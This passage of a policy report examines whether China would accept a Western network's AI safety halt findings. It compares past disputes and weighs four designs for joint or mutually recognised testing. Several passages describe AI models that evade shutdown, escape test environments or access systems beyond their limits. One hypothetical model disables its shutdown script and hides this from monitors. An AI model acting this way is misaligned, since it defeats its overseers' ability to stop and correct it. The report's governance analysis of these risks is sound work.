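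The audit agreement went ahead even though relations between China and the United States were very poor. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan at the start of that month, and China had responded by cancelling military talks and suspending climate talks with Washington.

Beijing also stayed in the agreement after the board published critical findings and imposed fines. In its first inspection reports, published in May 2023, the board found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined. That November it fined three audit firms in the mainland and Hong Kong a total of $7.9 million.

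Two weeks before the signing, though, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing may have been more willing to open the files once it knew the most sensitive ones would soon be out of reach.

### Seats, costs and politics

| Case | Seat | Chinese participation in the work | Cost to China of rejection | Political climate | Result |
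|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea | Could have named an arbitrator; declined | None | Criticism, no penalty | Hostile, then warmer with Manila for some years | Rejected; little compliance |
| Fukushima water | Member of the IAEA | One expert in a personal capacity; own sampling from 2024 | Small | Poor in 2023, better by 2025, hostile from November 2025 | Rejected, partly relaxed, import ban back |
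| COVID-19 origin | Member of the WHO | Half of the first team | Suspicion abroad, no penalty | Hostile | First report accepted, second phase refused |
| 737 MAX | None at the FAA | Experts on a side panel; own full review | Idle aircraft | Trade dispute | Grounded before the US, cleared a year after |
| Audit inspections | None on the US board | Negotiated the terms of access | About 200 companies delisted | Very poor | Accepted |

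China rejected or obstructed the work of the IAEA and the WHO, although it was a member of both. It gave way to the American audit board, on which it had no seat. A seat or a Chinese team member has therefore not been enough by itself to get China to accept an outside body's work, and in the audit case it was not necessary.

Participation can still be worthwhile, but it achieved more when China could do its own checks than when a Chinese expert contributed to somebody else's report. As an adviser to the IAEA, Liu could not take seawater samples back to a Chinese laboratory on his government's behalf. After 2024 Chinese experts could do roughly that, and the customs authority cited their results when it relaxed the ban. The aviation regulator likewise changed its mind about the MAX after its own review. In both cases China reached much the same conclusion as the outside body and presented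 it as its own.

The audit case differs from the others most in what China stood to lose by refusing. In the other cases, it risked losing some goodwill, some fish or the use of some aircraft. In the audit case, about 200 companies stood to lose access to American capital on a date fixed in law. The threat worked partly because Washington could carry it out alone and partly because the demand was narrow. The inspectors wanted to read audit files, and companies that let them could continue doing business.

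It is harder to see what would play this role in AI. The United States has already imposed chip controls, so it has less left to threaten, and new threats would only add to Beijing's doubts about American motives.

Political climate seems to matter most when China loses little by rejecting a finding. A dispute over Taiwan reversed the seafood opening within days, but an equally bitter one in August 2022 did not stop the audit agreement. If the pattern holds, Beijing's response to a Network finding that carried no penalty would depend a good deal on the state of relations that month. A halt would have to last for many months, whatever the state of relations. The MAX and the seafood ban both show that China can reopen a question for political reasons after the technical issues are settled.

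### An American precedent

Other countries have behaved similarly. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over its support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction. When the court disagreed, the United States withdrew from the case in January 1985, and later that year it ended its general acceptance of the court's authority.

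The court ruled on 27 June 1986 that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge on the court, dissented. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for full compliance that October and never paid. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

The American case closely resembles the South China Sea case. In both, a great power that had joined a system of binding judgment lost to a much smaller country, denied that the judges had jurisdiction and waited until the pressure faded. One of the judges in the American case was American, which made no difference. The United States could respond the same way to a halt determination against an American company, and President Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that it would.

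### How far the comparison goes

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four influences, especially when several changed at once. The sample is also skewed towards disputes, because a government that quietly accepts an outside finding rarely makes news. A list drawn from trade rulings would make China look more compliant. For example, China abolished its export quotas on rare earths after losing a World Trade Organization case in 2014.

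Each case also differs from an AI halt. The arbitrators in the South China Sea case ruled on rights to the sea, where one side's loss is the other's gain, whereas loss of control could harm both. The COVID-19 study examined a past event for which China might be blamed, while a halt determination would concern a future risk. The audit dispute was about access to files. The MAX was a foreign product, and two crashes had provided evidence against it, but testers would be trying to stop an AI system before any accident had happened.

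In the Fukushima case, the IAEA told China that the water release was safe, and China answered that it might be dangerous. China also rejected the FAA's assurances about the MAX, both when the FAA first judged the aircraft safe and when it cleared it to fly again in 2020. A cautious government might refuse such reassurance for honest reasons, but the refusals also burdened a foreign industry. A Network finding would differ because it would be a warning, and the burden of accepting it could fall on Chinese companies.

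Of these cases, only the Boeing 737 MAX shows Beijing acting quickly on signs of danger. It grounded the aircraft on thin evidence, and the American regulator disagreed, but the manufacturer was American and China had other aircraft to fly.

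## Designs for joint or mutually recognised determinations

China cleared the 737 MAX and relaxed its seafood ban only after Chinese experts had run their own checks. Negotiators could build such checks into a halt determination from the start. China could join the Network, or Chinese and Network testers could test together and write a joint report. Each side could also test separately and recognise the other's results, or both could leave the assessment to a third party.

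The last two rows of the table are estimates.

| | Membership | Joint team | Mutual recognition | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Each member, mostly models from its own country | Chinese and Network testers together | Each side's institutes, separately | A UN body or an institute in a host state |
| Who sees what | Members share methods and drafts | The whole team watches the same trials | Each side sees its own models and the other's reports | The third party sees the models; governments see its report |
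| Who signs | The members that agree | A leader from each side | The institute that ran the test; the other side signs a recognition | The third party alone |
| What reaches Beijing | A draft, through China's institute | A first-hand account from Chinese testers | A score on a test that Chinese laboratories also run | A finished report |
| Likely degree of acceptance | Using it as evidence | Acting on it at home | Acting on it at home; legally bound if a treaty adopts the protocol | Legally bound on paper, using it as evidence in practice |
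| Likely failure | Serious work moves elsewhere | Deadlock, or no entry for Chinese testers | One side clears its own dangerous model | Neither side grants access |

Every design needs American as well as Chinese consent. In September President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

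Whichever design they chose, governments would also have to agree beforehand on how much danger is too much.

### China as a member of the Network

Membership would be the easiest design to set up, because the Network already meets, runs joint exercises and agrees on methods. It is less clear who would represent China. After the Shanghai workshop, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reported that CnAISDA describes itself as representing the country and wants to work more closely with safety institutes abroad. But CnAISDA has no testers of its own. The CAC's technical centre could reach senior officials faster, though Western members might hesitate to share methods with an agency that also censors the internet. China could send CnAISDA to the meetings and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to the joint exercises.

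A Chinese member could read the Network's papers in draft and object before publication, but it still could not inspect an American model. When another member raised an alarm, Beijing would receive a draft report and the opinion of a Chinese expert who knew its authors. That would weaken the complaint about exclusive "small circles" and make the finding easier to cite. Membership probably would not be enough to stop a Chinese training run, since China rejected the IAEA's report on the Fukushima water discharge despite belonging to the agency.

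The most likely failure is that China joins the Network and the important work moves elsewhere. Britain and the United States already test closed models together outside the Network's joint exercises. They could keep doing so and leave only uncontroversial subjects to the full membership.

A modest first step would be to invite a Chinese institute to a joint exercise on an open-weight model, whose parameters are already public and so need no protection from theft. Another possible topic is how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, a question Matt Sheehan raised at Brookings in October, according to China Daily. Developers in both countries had failed to do this over the summer.

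### One team and one report

Suppose a team has twelve testers, six from Chinese institutes and six from Network members, with a leader from each side. The model stays on the developer's computers, and nobody copies its parameters. The testers sit at terminals in a secure room at the company, run the trials they have agreed on, and read the model's answers and the record of its actions. The developer checks the logs for trade secrets before the testers take them away, and both leaders sign the report.

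Six Chinese experts could then tell Beijing that they had watched the model evade shutdown. China could hardly get better evidence about a closed American model without having the model itself. Officials might act on it within China, partly because the people recommending a halt would be Chinese.

The WHO's mission to Wuhan also had equal numbers from each side, but the Chinese side had collected most of the data. At an American company, the American side would control the data, and the Chinese testers would wonder what the company had withheld. It would help if the team settled its list of tests before arriving and if each leader could publish a separate statement. This might produce two reports instead of one, but neither leader would have to give up a conclusion to get the other's signature.

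Beijing would presumably have to admit American testers to Chinese companies on the same terms. It accepted American audit inspectors only when about 200 companies faced delisting, and an unreleased model is at least as sensitive as an audit file.

### Separate tests under one protocol

Under mutual recognition, Network institutes test American and European models, Chinese institutes test Chinese ones, and each side accepts the other's results if the tests followed an agreed protocol. James Lewis, the former negotiator at the Brookings event, thought standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject for talks than arms control.

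Product testing already uses mutual recognition. Foreign buyers and regulators often accept a Chinese laboratory's certificate that a toy contains no lead without visiting the laboratory. China's national accreditation body has inspected the laboratory against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff competence, equipment, records, impartiality and measurement error. Foreign accreditation bodies have in turn inspected the Chinese body under an international arrangement dating from 2000. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, runs one of the American bodies in the same arrangement.

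Accreditation has not stopped politics from affecting which laboratories a country accepts. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to bar laboratories controlled by the Chinese government from testing electronics for the American market, even if they are accredited.

In aviation, the manufacturer's home country certifies a new design, and other countries decide how much of that work to repeat. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that Chinese law recognises foreign airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's minimum. Countries can still act alone, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner from there crashed in Sinai.

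A safety warning resembles a halt determination more closely than a certificate does. Under international aviation rules, the country that certified a design must send mandatory safety instructions to the countries that fly it. Each of them must either adopt the instructions or assess them and take suitable action. China is part of this system, so it must already respond to some American technical warnings, although it decides how.

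Under mutual recognition, each side would likewise warn about its own companies' products, so false alarms would be unlikely. Each side would instead worry that the other had cleared a dangerous model to protect a domestic company. The FAA's slowness to ground the Boeing 737 MAX suggests this fear is reasonable, and the protocol would have to address it.

### The working parts of mutual recognition

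The two sides would first need common definitions. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. Institutes might disagree about whether that was loss of control or a badly secured test. A workable definition would be narrower, for example that a model evades shutdown if an authorised person orders it to stop, it takes a step that delays or prevents the shutdown, and nobody has told it to resist. The protocol would also specify which tools the model has, whether its safeguards are on and how many trials the testers run.

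China and the Western countries could write these definitions in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The institutes could also write them among themselves. Scholefield and colleagues cite Kristina Fort's argument that this would be faster, even if people saw the result as less legitimate.

A reference test turns the definition into software that both sides run with the same prompts and scoring. The two sides could publish some practice questions and seal the rest so that developers could not train on them. They would first publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that neither side could rewrite the test after seeing a result. The other side would eventually have to see the questions to check the fingerprint, so the institutes would need a steady supply of new ones.

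Only accredited institutes could issue qualifying results. Inspectors would check that an institute has enough computing power, keeps complete logs and is independent of the developers it tests. The last condition would be hard to meet for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which competes with those developers, and for CAISI, which is part of a department that promotes American AI.

In a blind comparison run, an organiser sends the same models to every institute without revealing which ones are faulty. Medical laboratories do this with blood samples. For AI, the organiser could train some copies of an open-weight model to evade shutdown and leave others unchanged. The results would help Beijing estimate how often the Network warns falsely. In the earlier worked example, a warning alone justified a halt only if Beijing put that rate below 15%. If a Network institute gave false warnings on 15% of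 harmless models, it would have just under a 5% chance (0.85¹⁹) of testing 19 of them without a false warning. Nineteen clean results would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate was lower.

A blind run measures an institute's competence better than its honesty, because the institute could do well on practice models and then lie about a real one. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, particularly if the model can recognise a test.

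Observers would make lying harder. A Chinese observer at a British test could check the settings and count the trials without handling the model, and a British observer could do the same in Shanghai. The observer could also ask for randomly chosen trials to be repeated. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a similar check for AI chips, in which an inspector repeats a small part of a computation to see whether the owner reported it truthfully.

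If the testers had falsified 20 of 200 records, an observer who picked 20 records at random and repeated those trials would have an 89% chance of finding at least one falsified record. AI models answer partly at random, so the testers would need to save the random numbers used in each trial for the repeated results to match.

The protocol also needs a rule for conflicting results. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it evades shutdown in at least 12% of trials. A British institute sees this in 30 of 200 trials (15%), and a Chinese institute testing the same open-weight model sees it in 20 of 200 (10%). The results fall on opposite sides of the limit, but the gap of five percentage points is only 1.5 times its standard error of about 3.3 points. Chance could easily explain that, so the testers should run more trials. If each ran 1,000 and got the same percentages, the gap would be 3.4 standard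 errors. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the testers would have to look for a difference in their methods.

Governments would have to decide what to do while testing was under way. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Suppose two independent tests each catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones.

| Rule for a halt | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
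|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests must find danger | 81 | 19 | about 2 |
| One test is enough | 99 | 1 | about 88 |

A reasonable compromise would let one positive result pause training for a few weeks and require a second positive result to extend the pause. The second test is straightforward if the model is open-weight. If the model is closed, another institute on the same side would have to repeat the test with observers from the other side present.

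Mutual recognition could lead Beijing to act at home because its own laboratories would know the test well. It also fits a binding treaty best, since China would have accepted the procedure in advance. But it leaves the most room for one side to clear its own dangerous model, and observers can only watch the tests an institute chooses to run.

### A third party that both sides accept

China has long wanted the United Nations to lead on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the subject, which governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two.

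The panel could help with definitions and judge whether a test method is sound. It could not easily make a halt determination, because its job is to review existing research without prescribing policy. It has no laboratory or right of access to companies. Before the panel existed, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, recommended that it cover benefits as well as risks so that more countries would take part. A panel with such a broad task is poorly suited to an emergency. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it is unlikely to let the panel examine an unreleased American model.

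A new testing institute in Singapore would be more practical, since senior Chinese scientists already work with Singapore's AI safety institute. But the existing institute belongs to the Network, so Beijing might insist on a separate body with its own staff. The new body would need secure computers, skilled testers and permission to examine models from both countries. Many of the best testers come from the United States, Britain and China, and a team without them might miss a well-hidden danger.

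China and the United States could sign a treaty that binds them to accept the institute's findings. The South China Sea award gives reason to doubt that such a promise would hold when a finding harmed a party's interests. With a third party running the tests, Beijing would also have less evidence of its own than under a joint team or mutual recognition, because Chinese experts would read the report without having seen the tests. Both governments might approve of the institute in principle and then refuse it access.

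### China's place in existing proposals

The conditional treaty requires China to join but leaves China's role vague. Two other proposals define that role more clearly, though neither gives a network of institutes the power to declare a model too dangerous.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. China would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether Chinese rules met a minimum standard and whether officials enforced them. Members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries or to sell chips to those countries.

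This would spare Beijing a foreign ruling on a Chinese model. If a Chinese regulator declared a model dangerous or safe, its certificate would give other governments a reason to believe that finding. But the proposal does not guarantee China any particular role in running the organisation. The board would include both leading and less advanced AI countries, possibly with permanent seats for powerful states. A smaller group of like-minded countries could also start first and admit others later. If Western countries did that, China would face a chip ban if it failed to meet standards it had not written, which is close to its present complaint.

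The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft gives China much higher status. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and the draft gives special support to each country's own efforts to check on the other. In a talk a few months earlier, Scher had contrasted an international agency modelled on the IAEA with the treaties that Washington and Moscow ran themselves. The published draft combines the two approaches.

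Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that needs no halt determination. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so restrictions that depend on evidence of danger may come too late. China would then have to accept counts of chips and computation, which are easier for inspectors to verify than predictions of how a model will behave.

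But that ban would require China to give up far more, even without evidence against any particular model. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, already used about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to such a ban.

### Secrets, politics and delay

American companies would probably object first that Chinese testers might steal their technology. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have learned nuclear secrets through the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their own plan. The risk varies a good deal between the designs, and is greatest with a joint team and smallest with mutual recognition, where Chinese observers would see a model's behaviour but not its parameters. That restriction would make the evidence shallower, because a test of behaviour may miss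 a danger that shows only in the model's inner workings. Cleared staff from the developer's own country would have to look for such dangers.

Tests for loss of control are safer to share than tests for biological weapons, which may contain hazardous science. A shutdown test mostly contains an ordinary task, an order to stop and a record of what the model did. Exact details of how a model defeated a company's monitoring could help an attacker, so testers would have to withhold them until the company had fixed the weakness. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting cautiously with "selective sharing", which would limit the information shared about incidents and base discussions on what is already public.

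Export controls would be the biggest obstacle to a joint team. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a visiting Chinese tester counts as an export to China. The team would need to get a licence before any crisis, because officials could take months to approve one.

Mutual recognition needs less permission because the two sides could publish most of the protocol, and US export controls do not cover published information. The US Commerce Department also adopted a rule in 2022 that let American organisations share some less sensitive technology with blacklisted entities while working on standards, and it widened the rule in 2024. This could matter for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the blacklist. These allowances would not remove the suspicion that the chip controls create.

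Both governments might also choose testers for their loyalty. To limit this, each side could submit a list of candidates and let the other strike out some names, as parties to an arbitration sometimes do. Blind comparison runs would also help, by showing whether testers can reliably find planted faults, regardless of who chose them. Neither measure would stop a government from ordering a competent tester to withhold findings. A right to publish raw results immediately would make suppression harder, but a Chinese scientist might not dare to use it, and an American official might also hesitate.

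A joint team is the design most likely to deadlock, because either leader can refuse to sign. Mutual recognition at least leaves two complete sets of results when the sides disagree. The two sides could then send a joint team to investigate only that disagreement, which is a smaller task than assessing a model from scratch.

Delay is the most serious objection, because a model could escape while experts argue about definitions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft agreement would let the technical body change the agreement's limits at once when waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. The draft also provides for inspections within 24 hours when one country has credible concerns about another. A halt treaty could similarly act at once, pausing training while testers check the original finding.

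Governments can move this fast, as China did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. But grounding aircraft during an investigation is a long-established practice in aviation, and AI has no similar practice. The power to trigger a temporary halt would also tempt governments to raise false alarms, so the agreement would need to limit how often any one institute could use it.

### One alarm under four designs

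A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see, and milder versions of it have already happened. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026.

Suppose Britain's institute is testing an unreleased model with the consent of its American developer. In 40 of 200 trials, the model disables the shutdown script and hides this from its monitors. The developer stops training. A Chinese company is working on a closed model that outsiders think is about four months behind. Real estimates of the gap differ widely. CAISI put one Chinese model eight months behind in May, while Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the top Chinese models' benchmark scores were only about 3% lower.

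The British institute, the developer and CAISI know the full result on day 1. The table shows what others know, assuming the arrangement was in place before the alarm and everyone follows its rules.

| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | China's institute knows that another member has raised an alarm and what it concerns | Beijing has a draft report; Chinese testers are trying the method on open-weight models | Everyone has the published report, with China's signature or dissent; the Network knows nothing new about the Chinese model |
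| Joint team | The Chinese leader knows the main result and has told Beijing | Six Chinese testers have watched the American model evade shutdown | Both governments have the same report on the American model; the team has only begun work on the Chinese one |
| Mutual recognition | Chinese institutes know the score, the test version and the number of trials | A Chinese observer has watched a repeat; Beijing also knows the Chinese model's score, but Washington does not | Each side has the other's report and has recognised or disputed it |
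| Third party (Singapore) | The third party knows the main result; both governments know there is an alarm | The third party has its first results on the American model; Beijing knows nothing more | Both governments have a provisional report on the American model |

The UN panel would probably know little more on day 30 than newspapers had reported. Without any of these arrangements, Beijing might get a brief alert on day 1 through the new incident channel, if Washington decided to send one.

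Beijing gets the best evidence about the American model from joint staffing, but it gets results on the Chinese model soonest under mutual recognition. By day 7, Chinese officials would have a score that no foreign government could have influenced, but they would also have three weeks to hide a bad one. The protocol could reduce that temptation by requiring each side to register its test before running it and to let observers in from the start.

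Washington would not want to wait those three weeks. If the American developer stopped and the Chinese company continued at the same speed, a four-month lead would shrink to about three months by day 30. American officials would therefore ask for a temporary Chinese pause on day 1, when Beijing's only evidence would be a foreign score.

A passing result for the Chinese model could make agreement harder. The model might pass on day 7 because it was not yet capable enough to evade shutdown, then fail four months later. Both institutes would have tested correctly, and each side could recognise the other's result. But because only the American model would have been found dangerous, Beijing could accept the finding in full and keep training. To prevent that, the protocol would have to specify in advance when a danger in the leading model also obliges developers of less advanced models to stop.
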